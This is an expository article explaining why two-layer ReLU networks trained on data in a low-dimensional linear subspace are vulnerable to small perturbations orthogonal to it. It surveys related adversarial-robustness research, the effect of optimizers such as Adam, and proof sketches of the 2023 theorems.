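# Two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in a linear subspace, and their sensitivity to perturbations orthogonal to it

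## What does it mean to perturb an input orthogonally to the data?

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a different answer. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a modified sample that stays similar to the original, for instance under some measure of distance, but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The usual illustration is a photograph that looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. independently reported such examples in 2013, and researchers still do not agree on why trained neural networks are so vulnerable to them.

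A linear subspace is a flat region through the origin, such as a line or a plane. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained on data lying entirely in such a subspace become sensitive in the directions orthogonal (at right angles) to it. The training data do not vary along these directions.

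### The network and its training

An input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and so a point x in d-dimensional space. A two-layer ReLU network turns it into a single number:

N(x) = Σ u_i max(w_i·x, 0), with the sum running over i = 1, …, m.

Each term is one hidden neuron, and the number of neurons, m, is the network's width. Neuron i takes the dot product of the input with its weight vector w_i, replaces a negative result with zero (this step is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit), and multiplies the result by an output weight u_i. A neuron is active at x if w_i·x is non-negative. The sign of N(x) is the predicted label, +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where N(x) = 0, and the distance from x to the boundary is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the sign of the output. Lengths here are Euclidean.

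Training starts from random weights. The initialization scale, β, is the standard deviation of each first-layer weight at the start. At each step, gradient descent computes how the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, depends on each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent uses only some of the examples at each step.

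The loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the label times the network's output. It is about 0.69 at q = 0 and about 0.007 at q = 5. Its slope shrinks exponentially as q grows, so an example that the network already classifies confidently has almost no further influence on the weights. The smallest q over the training set is called the output margin. Because it measures the network's output rather than distance in input space, it can be large even when the decision boundary is very close to the data.

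### Points on a line

In a two-dimensional example (d = 2), every training point lies on the line y = x, between (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Points in the lower left have label −1 and points in the upper right have label +1. The line is the data subspace P, the linear subspace that contains every training input. In general, P has dimension d − ℓ, where ℓ is the number of independent directions orthogonal to it. Here ℓ = 1, and the orthogonal direction runs from upper left to lower right. With images, ℓ can be large. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, brightening only that pixel is an orthogonal perturbation.

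Now replace the network for a moment by the simplest possible classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, whose boundary is a straight line. Split w into a part of size a along the data line and a part of size c across it. For a data point at position s on the line,

f = a·s + b.

The labels constrain only a and b, by requiring the crossing point s = −b/a to fall in the gap between the two classes. Every value of c gives the same outputs and the same loss, on the training points and on any later test point from the line. But c affects the angle between the boundary and the data line. With c = 0 the boundary is perpendicular to the data line, and no orthogonal step, however long, changes the predicted class. With c = 10a the angle is about 6°, and a point one unit from the crossing changes class after an orthogonal step of only 0.1.

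That sideways step is an odd thing to be fooled by. If x₀ and x′ are both in P and z is orthogonal to P, Pythagoras gives

‖x₀ + z − x′‖² = ‖x₀ − x′‖² + ‖z‖².

An orthogonal perturbation moves the input farther from every point of P, including every example of the other class, and x₀ is still the closest point of P to the perturbed input. A step of length 0.1, for example, increases a distance of 1 to about 1.005. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns the label of the closest training point, would never change its output, because all the squared distances grow by the same amount. A perturbation inside P, however, can move the input towards real examples of the other class, and then a change of output may be correct.

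### Where the idea came from

The free tilt is the central observation of *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016). Tanay and Griffin disputed the accepted explanation at the time, from Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, that many tiny input changes can add up to a large change in a linear model's output when the input has many dimensions. They argued that the output on the unperturbed input also grows with the dimension, so the ratio of the change to that output stays constant. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool relative to the size of the images.

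They proposed instead that the data occupy a thin region of the input space, while the boundary extends beyond it and may lie close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. For linear classifiers, they proved that tilting the boundary from an angle θ₀ to θ₀ + θ along a direction of zero variance multiplies every classification score by cos(θ₀ + θ)/cos θ₀. This factor is positive as long as the new angle is below 90°, so no classification changes. When the variance is small but not zero, few classifications change. In an example with normally distributed data and a variance of one millionth in the tilted direction (against 1 in the other), moving the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changed 0.2% of the classifications.

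Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt in practice to overfitting. They argued that a classifier with too little regularization (a penalty on large weights) uses low-variance directions to fit the last few training points. This is plausible where the variance is small, but it cannot be the reason where the variance is zero. Using a direction in which the data never vary cannot improve the fit, and the linear support vector machines they trained would put no weight on it. Melamed and colleagues found another source of tilt for that case, the random starting weights, which training never changes in the orthogonal directions. Between these two studies, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applied the idea of a tilted boundary to deep networks and conjectured that adversarial training, which trains on perturbed inputs with their correct labels, removes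 the tilt.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, drew attention to the number of directions in which a decision boundary can tilt. They allowed the data to lie on a curved surface, or manifold, and defined its codimension as the dimension of the surrounding space minus that of the manifold; for a flat subspace this is ℓ. A classifier that withstands all perturbations of length ε must be correct everywhere in a tube of radius ε around the data, and the tube has all d dimensions even if the data have only one or two. In one experiment, they placed two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in a common plane, sampled 1,000 training points from each, and embedded the plane in spaces of increasing dimension. Averaged over 20 training runs, networks became steadily easier to fool as the codimension grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled the same adversarial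 examples almost perfectly.

They also measured the directions of the perturbations. In codimension 1, 88% lay within 10° of a direction normal to the circle, and in codimension 500, 93% did. The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. The circle has only one tangent direction at each point, so almost every random direction in 501 dimensions passes this test, compared with one in nine in two dimensions. The 88% concerns perturbations in the plane of the circles, where a normal direction can point straight at the other class. Being normal to the manifold is therefore a weaker condition than being orthogonal to the data subspace. The steady loss of robustness is better evidence that codimension matters.

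Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, plotted how the decision boundary moves during training. They trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden neurons on points along a line in the plane, and again on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. Within a few passes through the data, the boundary moved until it lay almost along the data, a phase they called clinging. Then it slowly bent into shallow dimples that put each training point on its correct side. When the data lie on a line, such a boundary still crosses the line wherever the label changes, but at a shallow angle, and a short step perpendicular to the line reaches the boundary from any point on it.

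Shamir and colleagues reasoned that training prefers this shape because a gentle bend is enough to fit the labels if the output changes steeply across the data. They compared training to hammering a thin metal sheet. They offered this explanation as intuition and did not prove it.

They also looked for the effect in real images, approximating the image manifold near each test picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. An attack confined to directions off the manifold needed perturbations only 1 to 3% longer than an unrestricted attack. An attack confined to the manifold needed perturbations 3.6 times as long as an unrestricted attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and 5.7 times on ImageNet (larger photographs). But most of the input dimensions are off the manifold, so even a locally linear function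 whose slope pointed in a random direction would give ratios of about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The measurements therefore show sensitivity off the manifold, but little sign that the networks are more sensitive there than the number of off-manifold dimensions would explain.

The location of the manifold is always somewhat uncertain for photographs, so *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used 66 million artificially generated training images, whose manifold is known. Ordinary adversarial examples were still common, and they lay off the manifold. The attack was over 90% less effective when it was restricted to the manifold, or when the training data included small perturbations. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) returned to data in a plane in three dimensions. Ordinary training did not produce a boundary perpendicular to the plane, but training on points displaced perpendicularly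 from the plane came close. We would expect this from the calculation with c, because only the displaced points constrain the tilt.

The most recent measurements concern how many directions lead to a nearby decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. For ordinarily trained networks, the perturbations became visible only beyond about the fiftieth direction. A single unlucky tilt of the boundary can't easily explain why it is so close in so many independent directions, but the experiment did not compare these directions with the ones in which the images themselves vary.

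### The setting of the 2023 theorems

In a NeurIPS paper, Melamed and colleagues studied linear subspaces and two-layer networks instead of curved manifolds and deep networks so that they could prove their results. Their network is the N(x) above, with no bias terms inside or outside the ReLU. Each first-layer weight vector w_i is initially drawn from the normal distribution N(0, I/d), so its d coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/d. This gives the standard initialization scale, β = 1/√d, and makes the initial length of each w_i close to 1. Each output weight u_i is set to +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability and stays fixed. Usual practice is to draw the output weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√m and train them too, but fixing them makes the analysis easier. Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent then trains only the first layer to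 reduce the logistic loss.

The training inputs lie in a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, with ℓ at least 1. There can be any number of them, in any arrangement and with any labels. The theorems apply to every point x₀ in P, including points that were not in the training set. Melamed and colleagues consider inputs whose coordinates are of order 1, so ‖x₀‖ is about √d. A perturbation is small if it is much shorter than this, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels.

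Without biases, doubling x doubles N(x), so the network gives the same answer all along a ray from the origin, and the boundary can cross the line y = x only at the origin. The illustrations in the 2023 paper come from a more flexible network, with width 100 and biases in both layers. Both layers were trained on seven evenly spaced points on y = x until the output margin reached 0.3. A rather short step perpendicular to the line was enough to reach this network's boundary. This suggests that the effect is not an artefact of the simplifications, but the theorems do not cover this network.

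The theorems do not strictly cover the three-dimensional experiments of 2021 either. Those data lay in the plane z = 0.5, which does not pass through the origin, so the smallest linear subspace containing it is the whole three-dimensional space. No direction is then orthogonal to the data in the theorems' sense.

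## Why does training leave part of the weights unchanged, and how large a gradient results?

The gradient of the loss for a first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs. If all the inputs lie in P, a gradient step changes only the component of each weight vector in P, and the component orthogonal to P keeps its random starting value. Melamed and colleagues prove this as Theorem A.2, and their other results depend on it.

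### The freezing argument

Take one training example with input x and label y, and let q = y·N(x). The weight vector w_i affects N(x) only through the term u_i max(w_i·x, 0). The derivative of this term with respect to w_i is u_i x if neuron i is active at x, and zero if it is not. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L(q)/∂w_i = L′(q) · y · u_i · a_i · x,

where a_i is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Everything in front of x is a single number. The current weights affect the size and sign of that number, but the gradient always points along x or directly against it.

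Now split each weight vector into two parts, w_i = p_i + h_i, with p_i in P and h_i orthogonal to P. The gradient over a whole training set is a sum of multiples of the inputs x_1, x_2, …, so after any number of steps

w_i = (starting value of w_i) + Σ c_ij x_j, with the sum running over the training inputs.

Training determines only the coefficients c_ij. Every x_j lies in P, so the sum changes p_i but leaves h_i, the frozen component, unchanged.

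Very little of this argument is specific to the 2023 setting. Using another differentiable loss changes only the number L′(q), and stochastic gradient descent leaves some terms out of the sum. Training the output weights makes u_i vary from step to step, and adding a bias inside the ReLU changes which neurons are active, but in both cases the gradient is still a multiple of x. The same part of the weights therefore stays unchanged in the network that Melamed and colleagues used for their illustrations, which has biases and two trained layers.

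This argument also applies to deep networks if the first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input coordinate has its own weight into every first-layer neuron. For each training example x, the gradient for a first-layer neuron's weights is still a multiple of x, and the later layers affect only the multiplier. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to many patches of an image, so the gradient for the filter is a combination of patches. If one pixel is black in every training image, training never changes the weights for that pixel in a fully connected layer, but a filter usually has no such unchanged weights, because each of its weights also multiplies other pixels.

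This observation predates its use for adversarial examples. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) used it for linear least squares, where a method that starts at zero and only adds up gradients never leaves the span of the data. *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) used it to prove a limit on learning for any network with a fully connected input layer. The paper considers d mutually orthogonal inputs with random labels of +1 or −1, which a single linear rule can fit perfectly. After training on k of the inputs, the network's average squared error over all d is at least 1 − k/d, or one half when k = d/2. The remaining inputs are orthogonal to the whole training set, so the network learns nothing about them. The untrained directions therefore matter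 for legitimate inputs in that problem, whereas in the setting of Melamed and colleagues legitimate inputs have no component in those directions, and the damage appears only when someone perturbs an input.

### One gradient step on the line y = x

Consider a network with two neurons:

w_1 = (0.9, −0.3), with output weight +1/√2,
w_2 = (−0.2, 0.8), with output weight −1/√2.

The only training point is (1, 1), with label +1. Both weight vectors have the same component along the line y = x, p_1 = p_2 = (0.3, 0.3). Their components perpendicular to that line are h_1 = (0.6, −0.6) and h_2 = (−0.5, 0.5).

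Both neurons are active at (1, 1), and both dot products equal 0.6. The two terms cancel, so N = 0, the loss is 0.69 and L′(0) = −1/2. The gradient is −0.354·(1, 1) for w_1 and +0.354·(1, 1) for w_2. A gradient step of size 0.4 gives

w_1 = (1.041, −0.159) and w_2 = (−0.341, 0.659).

The step lowered the loss to 0.51, and the output is now 0.4. It changed p_1 to (0.441, 0.441) and p_2 to (0.159, 0.159). Subtracting these from the new weight vectors gives the same h_1 and h_2 as before.

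The network's sensitivity to perturbations depends on the gradient of its output with respect to the input, which at (1, 1) is (w_1 − w_2)/√2. The step increased the length of the gradient's component along the line from 0 to 0.28 and left the component across the line at 1.1. More training would make the network steeper along the line, as fitting the labels requires, but the slope across it would stay at 1.1 for as long as both neurons remain active at (1, 1). Moving the input by t towards the upper left changes the output to 0.4 − 1.1t. The output reaches zero at t = 0.36, compared with the input's length of 1.41, and beyond that the network gives the wrong label.

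### Rotating the data

The line y = x is at 45° to the axes, so the frozen part of a weight vector mixes both coordinates. The proofs are easier to write if P is the span of the first d − ℓ axes, because the frozen components are then the last ℓ coordinates of each weight vector. Theorem A.1 in the 2023 paper shows that this choice loses no generality.

Let R be a rotation (or a reflection) that carries P onto the span of those first axes. Suppose one training run uses the inputs x_j and starts from the weight vectors w_i, while another uses the inputs Rx_j and starts from Rw_i. R preserves dot products, so Rw_i·Rx_j = w_i·x_j, and both networks have the same active neurons, outputs and losses at the first step. Where a gradient in the first run contains a multiple of x_j, the corresponding gradient in the second contains the same multiple of Rx_j. After the step, the second run's weight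 vectors are therefore still R times those of the first, and the same argument applies to every later step.

Training on the rotated data would start from fresh random weights rather than Rw_i, but the two have the same distribution because the normal distribution N(0, I/d) is the same in all directions. The probability that the trained network has an orthogonal gradient of at least c is therefore the same for the original and rotated data. The same is true of the probability that some orthogonal perturbation of a given length flips a label.

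This step, unlike the freezing, depends on the normal distribution. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) lists the choices under which a fully connected network of any depth makes the same predictions after all the data is rotated: gradient descent or SGD, with or without momentum, independent normal starting weights in the first layer, and no weight penalty other than L2. PyTorch by default draws starting weights from a uniform distribution, which is not the same in all directions. Training still freezes the orthogonal parts of such weights, but their distribution depends somewhat on how P is oriented relative to the axes.

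### Optimizers that break the freezing

Weight decay is on Li and colleagues' list and is rotation-equivariant, but it changes the part of the weights that would otherwise stay fixed. At each step it adds a multiple of the weight vector rather than of a training input, so it shrinks both p_i and h_i.

Without weight decay, an optimizer leaves the part of the weights orthogonal to P unchanged if its update depends only on the current gradient and rotates with it. Let G be the matrix whose rows are the gradients for w_1, …, w_m. Any such update must have the form H(GGᵀ)G, where the matrix H depends only on the dot products between the rows of G. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) includes this theorem and credits it to Villar and colleagues (2021). Singh studied products of two trained matrices, but the theorem is pure matrix algebra and applies here too. Each row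 of the update is a linear combination of the rows of G, which all lie in P, so the update's rows also lie in P.

Momentum adds up past gradients, and the result stays in P because every gradient lies in P. The optimizer Muon replaces this accumulated gradient matrix with one whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026), this operation preserves the matrix's singular subspaces, so the rows of the new matrix span the same part of P. In Singh's classification, gradient descent, Muon and Shampoo (an optimizer that rescales whole matrices) rotate with the data, while Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not.

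Adam is the important case because it is the default optimizer in much of deep learning. It divides each coordinate of a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's typical size. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) traces Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinate axes to this element-wise division.

For data on the line y = x, the division doesn't push the weights off the data's direction, because both coordinates of the gradient are equal at every step and Adam's step is therefore also a multiple of (1, 1). For data on the line y = 2x, each neuron's gradient is a multiple of (1, 2). As *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) notes, Adam's first step has the same direction as that of SignGD, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate. That direction is (1, 1) or (−1, −1),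 and neither is on the line. If the step has size η in each coordinate, the weight vector moves by 3η/√5 ≈ 1.34η along the data and a third as far, η/√5 ≈ 0.45η, in the orthogonal direction, where it was supposed to stay unchanged. Later steps have the same direction, apart from the effect of a small constant that Adam adds to avoid division by zero, because the factor of 2 between the coordinates cancels each time.

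This movement is systematic. If Adam trained a linear classifier on such data starting from zero, the weights would be proportional to (1, 1), about 18° away from the data line, so the boundary would be tilted even without random starting weights. Wilson and colleagues proved a related result for least squares. Under a condition on the data, Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp all converge from zero to a solution whose non-zero coordinates have equal size. This solution need not lie in the span of the data.

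In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) showed that the choice of axes can strongly affect a two-layer ReLU network. They trained on points from three clusters in the plane. Rotating the data by less than 6° changed Adam's decision boundary from a curve to a straight line, while gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. For SignGD they proved, under conditions on the clusters, that every weight vector turns towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1) whatever the angle of rotation. Their points span the plane, so no direction is orthogonal to the data, but the pull towards the diagonal is the same as on the line y = 2x.

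Adam does preserve the frozen components in one common case. If a pixel is black in every training image, its coordinate of every gradient is exactly zero, and so is Adam's step in that coordinate. More generally, Adam preserves the frozen components whenever P is the span of some of the coordinate axes. It usually doesn't when P comes from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most, because those directions normally mix many pixels. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover only gradient descent and SGD, so they can't be assumed to hold for Adam on a subspace of this kind.

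### The size of the orthogonal gradient

Proving a theorem also requires the frozen components to stay random in a useful sense after training. The gradient at a point x₀ depends on which neurons are active there, and training influences that. The proof must therefore rule out the possibility that training tends to deactivate neurons with large frozen components, which would leave the active neurons with unusually small ones.

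For any input x in P, w_i·x = p_i·x, because h_i·x = 0. The outputs on the training set, the losses and the gradients therefore depend on the vectors p_i and the output weights, but not on the h_i. At the start, the h_i are independent of the p_i, because orthogonal parts of a vector from N(0, I/d) are independent. They are therefore also independent of the trained p_i, and of the set S of neurons active at x₀, since x₀ lies in P. Conditional on the course of training, the h_i are still independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1/d in each of ℓ directions.

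The choice of x₀ and the decision to stop training must not depend on the frozen components. This rules out searching P for the most robust point, or stopping when the network passes a test against orthogonal attacks. Stopping when the error on ordinary test data is low enough is fine if those data lie in P.

Theorem 4.1 now follows in a few lines. Let k be the number of neurons in S. Near x₀, the network is the sum of u_i (w_i·x) over the active neurons, so its gradient with respect to the input is Σ u_i w_i over S. The orthogonal part of this gradient is

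g = Σ u_i h_i, with the sum running over S.

Each u_i is +1/√m or −1/√m, so u_i h_i has variance 1/(md) in each direction. Adding k independent terms multiplies the variance by k. The squared length of g is therefore k/(md) times the sum of ℓ squared standard normal variables, and this sum has mean ℓ. A standard inequality of Laurent and Massart states that it falls below ℓ − 2√(ℓt) with probability at most e^(−t). Setting t = ℓ/16 turns the threshold into ℓ/2, so

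‖g‖ ≥ √(kℓ/(2md)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16).

(The proof in the paper's appendix gives the variance of the frozen weights as 1/√d at one point. This is a misprint for 1/d, the value in the paper's setup, from which the stated bound follows.)

For example, images of 784 pixels whose data subspace has dimension 32 give d = 784 and ℓ = 752. If half the neurons are active, kℓ/(md) = 0.48. The guaranteed length is then √0.24 ≈ 0.49, and the probability of a shorter gradient is at most e^(−47), or about 4 in 10²¹. The typical length is √0.48 ≈ 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Melamed and colleagues accepted a guaranteed length √2 times smaller than the typical one to get a simple formula and an extremely small probability of failure.

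The guarantee is much weaker when there are few orthogonal directions. The guaranteed probability is 99.8% for ℓ = 100, 63% for ℓ = 16, and 6% for ℓ = 1, as in the two-dimensional example, where the true probability is about 48%. The theorem allows any ℓ ≥ 1, but it is informative only when ℓ is at least a few dozen.

The bound depends on the fractions ℓ/d and k/m, not on the width alone. The data determine ℓ/d, but the fraction k/m of active neurons depends on the outcome of training, and the theorem does not bound it. The networks have no biases, so a neuron that is inactive at x₀ is active at −x₀. For any two opposite points in P, at least half of the neurons must therefore be active at one of them. The fraction could in principle be small at the other.

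Corollary 4.1 shows that if ℓ is at least a fixed fraction of d and k is at least a fixed fraction of m, the orthogonal gradient stays above a positive constant as d grows, except with probability exponentially small in d. The proof also works when the output weights are trained. Those weights depend only on quantities within P, so the same calculation applies with the sum of u_i² over the active neurons in place of k/m.

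### From a gradient to a distance

Whether a gradient of length 0.69 is large depends on the size of the network's output, N(x₀). If the output were positive and the slope stayed constant, the distance to the decision boundary would be at most N(x₀) divided by the length of the gradient. A step of about 1.4 would bring an output of 1 to zero, but an output of 100 would take a step of about 144, five times the length of the image.

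Remark 3.1 in the 2023 paper estimates the outputs from the shape of the logistic loss. Its slope is

L′(q) = −e^(−q)/(1 + e^(−q)) = −1/(1 + e^q).

The formula in the remark has an extra factor q in the numerator, which is still there in the camera-ready version for NeurIPS. At q = 0 the formula gives a slope of 0, but the correct value is −1/2. For the large values of q that the remark needs, the formula overstates the slope, so an upper bound on the formula is also an upper bound on the true slope. The conclusion of Melamed and colleagues therefore stands.

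If the output margin has reached log²d, the square of the natural logarithm of d, the slope at every training example is below e^(−log²d) = d^(−log d). This shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d, so even d³ or d¹⁰ further steps barely move the weights. After a number of steps polynomial in d, the examples on the margin (those with the smallest q) therefore have outputs of at most about log²d, unless a single oversized step jumps past it. If the gradient is of constant size, this suggests that a perturbation of length about log²d could change the sign of these outputs. For inputs of length √d, that perturbation is far shorter than the input when d is large enough.

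The remark's argument is asymptotic, and the requirement that d be "large enough" rules out small images. For d = 784, the estimated perturbation has length log²d ≈ 44, which is longer than the image, at √d = 28. The two lengths are equal at about d = 5,500. Even at d = 1,000,000, the perturbation would have length 191, against an input length of 1,000.

The bound of log²d is also generous. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) derives the actual rates for networks whose output scales with a power of the trained weights. Here only the first layer learns, so doubling its weights doubles the output and the power is 1. Once the network fits all the labels, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the training time, and the length of the weights grows in proportion to log t. (For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.)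 A loss of about 1/t corresponds to an output margin of about log t, up to a constant, which is about 14 after a million units of time. In practice people often stop much earlier. With an output of 5 and a gradient of 0.69, the estimated perturbation of a 784-pixel image has a length of about 7, a quarter of the image's length.

Remark 3.1 covers only the examples on the margin, and other points can have larger outputs. The number of examples on the margin depends on the data. Melamed and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment with a two-layer network and points drawn uniformly from a sphere, in which over 90% of the training points were on the margin.

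### Why a large gradient does not prove that the label flips

All these distances are calculated as if the slope at x₀ continued until the output reaches zero. This assumption can fail for a single neuron with a positive output weight u. Its output, u max(w·x, 0), can be arbitrarily steep but is never negative. A perturbation against the gradient lowers the output to zero, where the neuron becomes inactive, and no perturbation, however long, produces the other label.

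Neurons that are inactive at x₀ can cause the same problem. In the example on the line y = x, the output after moving a distance t to the upper left was 0.4 − 1.1t. Suppose the network also has some neurons that are inactive at (1, 1) and that together contribute 2 max(t − 0.3, 0) along this path. They don't change the output or the gradient at (1, 1). But at t = 0.3, when the output has fallen to 0.07, they become active and the slope changes from −1.1 to +0.9. The output then rises again, and the label never changes in this direction.

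For a smooth function, a large enough gradient at x₀ would prove that a perturbation flips the label. If the gradient has length g at x₀ and changes by at most s per unit of distance, then after a step of length t against it the output is at most N(x₀) − gt + st²/2. This bound reaches zero for some t if g² ≥ 2s·N(x₀). A ReLU network has no such s, because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. Theorem 4.1 covers only the neurons active at x₀ and gives no information about how many others switch on along the way. To prove that the label flips, Melamed and colleagues therefore used a direction built from the frozen components of all the neurons, active or not, instead of the gradient. For this direction, they could bound the change in every neuron's input.

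## Does a small orthogonal perturbation really change the network's answer?

It does if the network is narrow enough compared with the number of orthogonal directions. Melamed and colleagues prove this as Theorem 5.1, using a perturbation built from the frozen components of all the neurons. These combine into one vector,

s = Σ sign(u_i) h_i, with the sum running over i = 1, …, m.

The vector s adds the frozen components of neurons with positive output weights and subtracts those of neurons with negative output weights. Moving an input along +s tends to raise the network's output, and moving it along −s tends to lower it.

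### The theorem

Take a point x₀ in P. Call a neuron supporting if its output weight has the same sign as N(x₀), and opposing if it has the other sign. Let k_opp be the number of opposing neurons that are active at x₀. (The k in Theorem 4.1 counted all the active neurons.) The theorem requires

ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The perturbation is

z = −αs if N(x₀) is positive, and z = +αs if it is negative, with α = 8√m·d·|N(x₀)|/(ℓ·k_opp).

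With probability at least 1 − 5(m·e^(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d) over the random starting weights, N(x₀ + z) has the opposite sign to N(x₀), and

‖z‖ ≤ 8√2·|N(x₀)|·(m/k_opp)·√(d/ℓ).

(The paper writes N(x₀) without the absolute value. For inputs with label −1 that would turn the perturbation the wrong way, so it must be a slip.)

The bound is proportional to the output, as is the estimate that divides the output by the slope. It also grows when few opposing neurons are active, and it is infinite when none are. For example, the output weights of a three-neuron network all have the same sign with probability 1/4, and such a network, like a single neuron, can never produce the other label. The stated probability therefore applies only to inputs where at least one opposing neuron is active.

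Training can reduce k_opp. A gradient step on an example with label +1 moves an active neuron's input weights towards that example if its output weight is positive, and away from it if its output weight is negative. An opposing neuron may therefore become inactive on that example. This effect can be small in a wide network. With 200 neurons, half of them active, raising the output on one example by 1 changes each active neuron's input by only about 0.14, compared with a typical initial size of 1. But many similar examples can push the same neurons much further, and the theorem gives no lower bound on k_opp.

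### How the proof works

Suppose N(x₀) is positive, so that z = −αs. The perturbation is orthogonal to P, so it changes the input of neuron i by w_i·z = h_i·z. Separating the neuron's own term in s from the others gives

h_i·z = −α·sign(u_i)·‖h_i‖² − α·r_i,

where r_i is the dot product of h_i with the rest of the sum. The own term has a known sign: it lowers the input of every supporting neuron and raises the input of every opposing neuron. The overlap r_i can have either sign.

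The proof must show that the own term is larger than the overlap. Each h_i has ℓ independent random coordinates with variance 1/d, so ‖h_i‖² is about ℓ/d. The overlap is a sum of products of independent mean-zero random numbers, which largely cancel, so its typical size is only about √(ℓm)/d. The own term is therefore about √(ℓ/m) times as large as the overlap, and is much larger when there are many more orthogonal directions than neurons. For d = 784, ℓ = 752 and three neurons, the own term is about 0.96 and the overlap about 0.05.

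Typical sizes are not enough for a proof, because a single neuron moving the wrong way could spoil the argument. Melamed and colleagues therefore use bounds that hold for all neurons at once. Except with small probability, every ‖h_i‖² is at least ℓ/(2d), and every overlap is at most √(2ℓ(m − 1)·log(m²d))/d. The condition on ℓ makes the second number at most half the first. The input of every supporting neuron then falls, and the input of every opposing neuron rises by at least

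C = αℓ/(4d).

The output can now be bounded one group at a time:

- A supporting neuron's contribution either falls or was already zero and stays zero.
- An active opposing neuron's input rises by at least C, which lowers the output by at least C/√m.
- An inactive opposing neuron either stays inactive or becomes active and lowers the output further. The proof counts this as zero.

Adding these up gives

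N(x₀ + z) ≤ N(x₀) − k_opp·C/√m = N(x₀) − 2N(x₀) = −N(x₀).

The chosen α thus moves the output at least as far below zero as it started above it. The guaranteed drop is proportional to α, so a perturbation in the same direction would change the label if it were more than half as long. The squared length of s is at most 2mℓ/d, except with probability e^(−ℓ/16), and multiplying the length of s by α gives the bound on ‖z‖.

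The two-neuron network on the line y = x shows why the number of orthogonal directions matters. Its frozen components were h_1 = (0.6, −0.6) and h_2 = (−0.5, 0.5), with output weights of opposite sign. Here s = h_1 − h_2 = (1.1, −1.1), and a step along −s lowers the supporting neuron's input and raises the opposing neuron's, as intended. If h_2 had been (0.5, −0.5), s would have been only (0.1, −0.1), and a step along −s would have lowered both inputs. With a single orthogonal direction, the two frozen components lie on the same line, so their overlap is comparable to their squared lengths. In hundreds of dimensions, random vectors are nearly orthogonal, so their overlap is much smaller than their squared lengths.

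### Why not follow the gradient?

Including every neuron in s gives each one its own term, which holds its input down or raises it as required. The gradient direction lowers the output fastest at first, but its orthogonal part is the sum of u_i h_i over the active neurons only. An inactive supporting neuron has no term of its own in that sum, so its input changes only through overlaps with other neurons. The inputs of about half of such neurons would rise, and some of these neurons could become active and push the output back up, as in the earlier example. Melamed and colleagues could not rule this out.

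This complicates the proof more than it hinders an attacker. For a 784-pixel image, a gradient step of length 1.4 changes a typical inactive neuron's input by about 0.05. If the inputs were still spread out as they were before training, with a typical size of 1, very few neurons would switch on. But the theorem allows any number of training points with any labels, so the proof can't rule out training runs that leave many supporting neurons with inputs just below zero.

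Perturbing along s instead of the orthogonal gradient reduces the initial slope only modestly. When half the neurons are active, the two directions are about 45° apart, so the slope along s is smaller by a factor of about √2.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, had already noted that a signed sum of weight vectors could replace the gradient in their proof. They studied untrained networks, where every component of the weight vectors is random. After training, only the frozen components are still known to be random, so Melamed and colleagues sum those.

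### One line of perturbation for every input

The vector s does not depend on x₀. The input determines only how far to move and whether to move along −s or +s. The move is along −s if the network classifies x₀ as +1, and along +s if it classifies x₀ as −1. The off-manifold perturbation in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also changes sign with the label.

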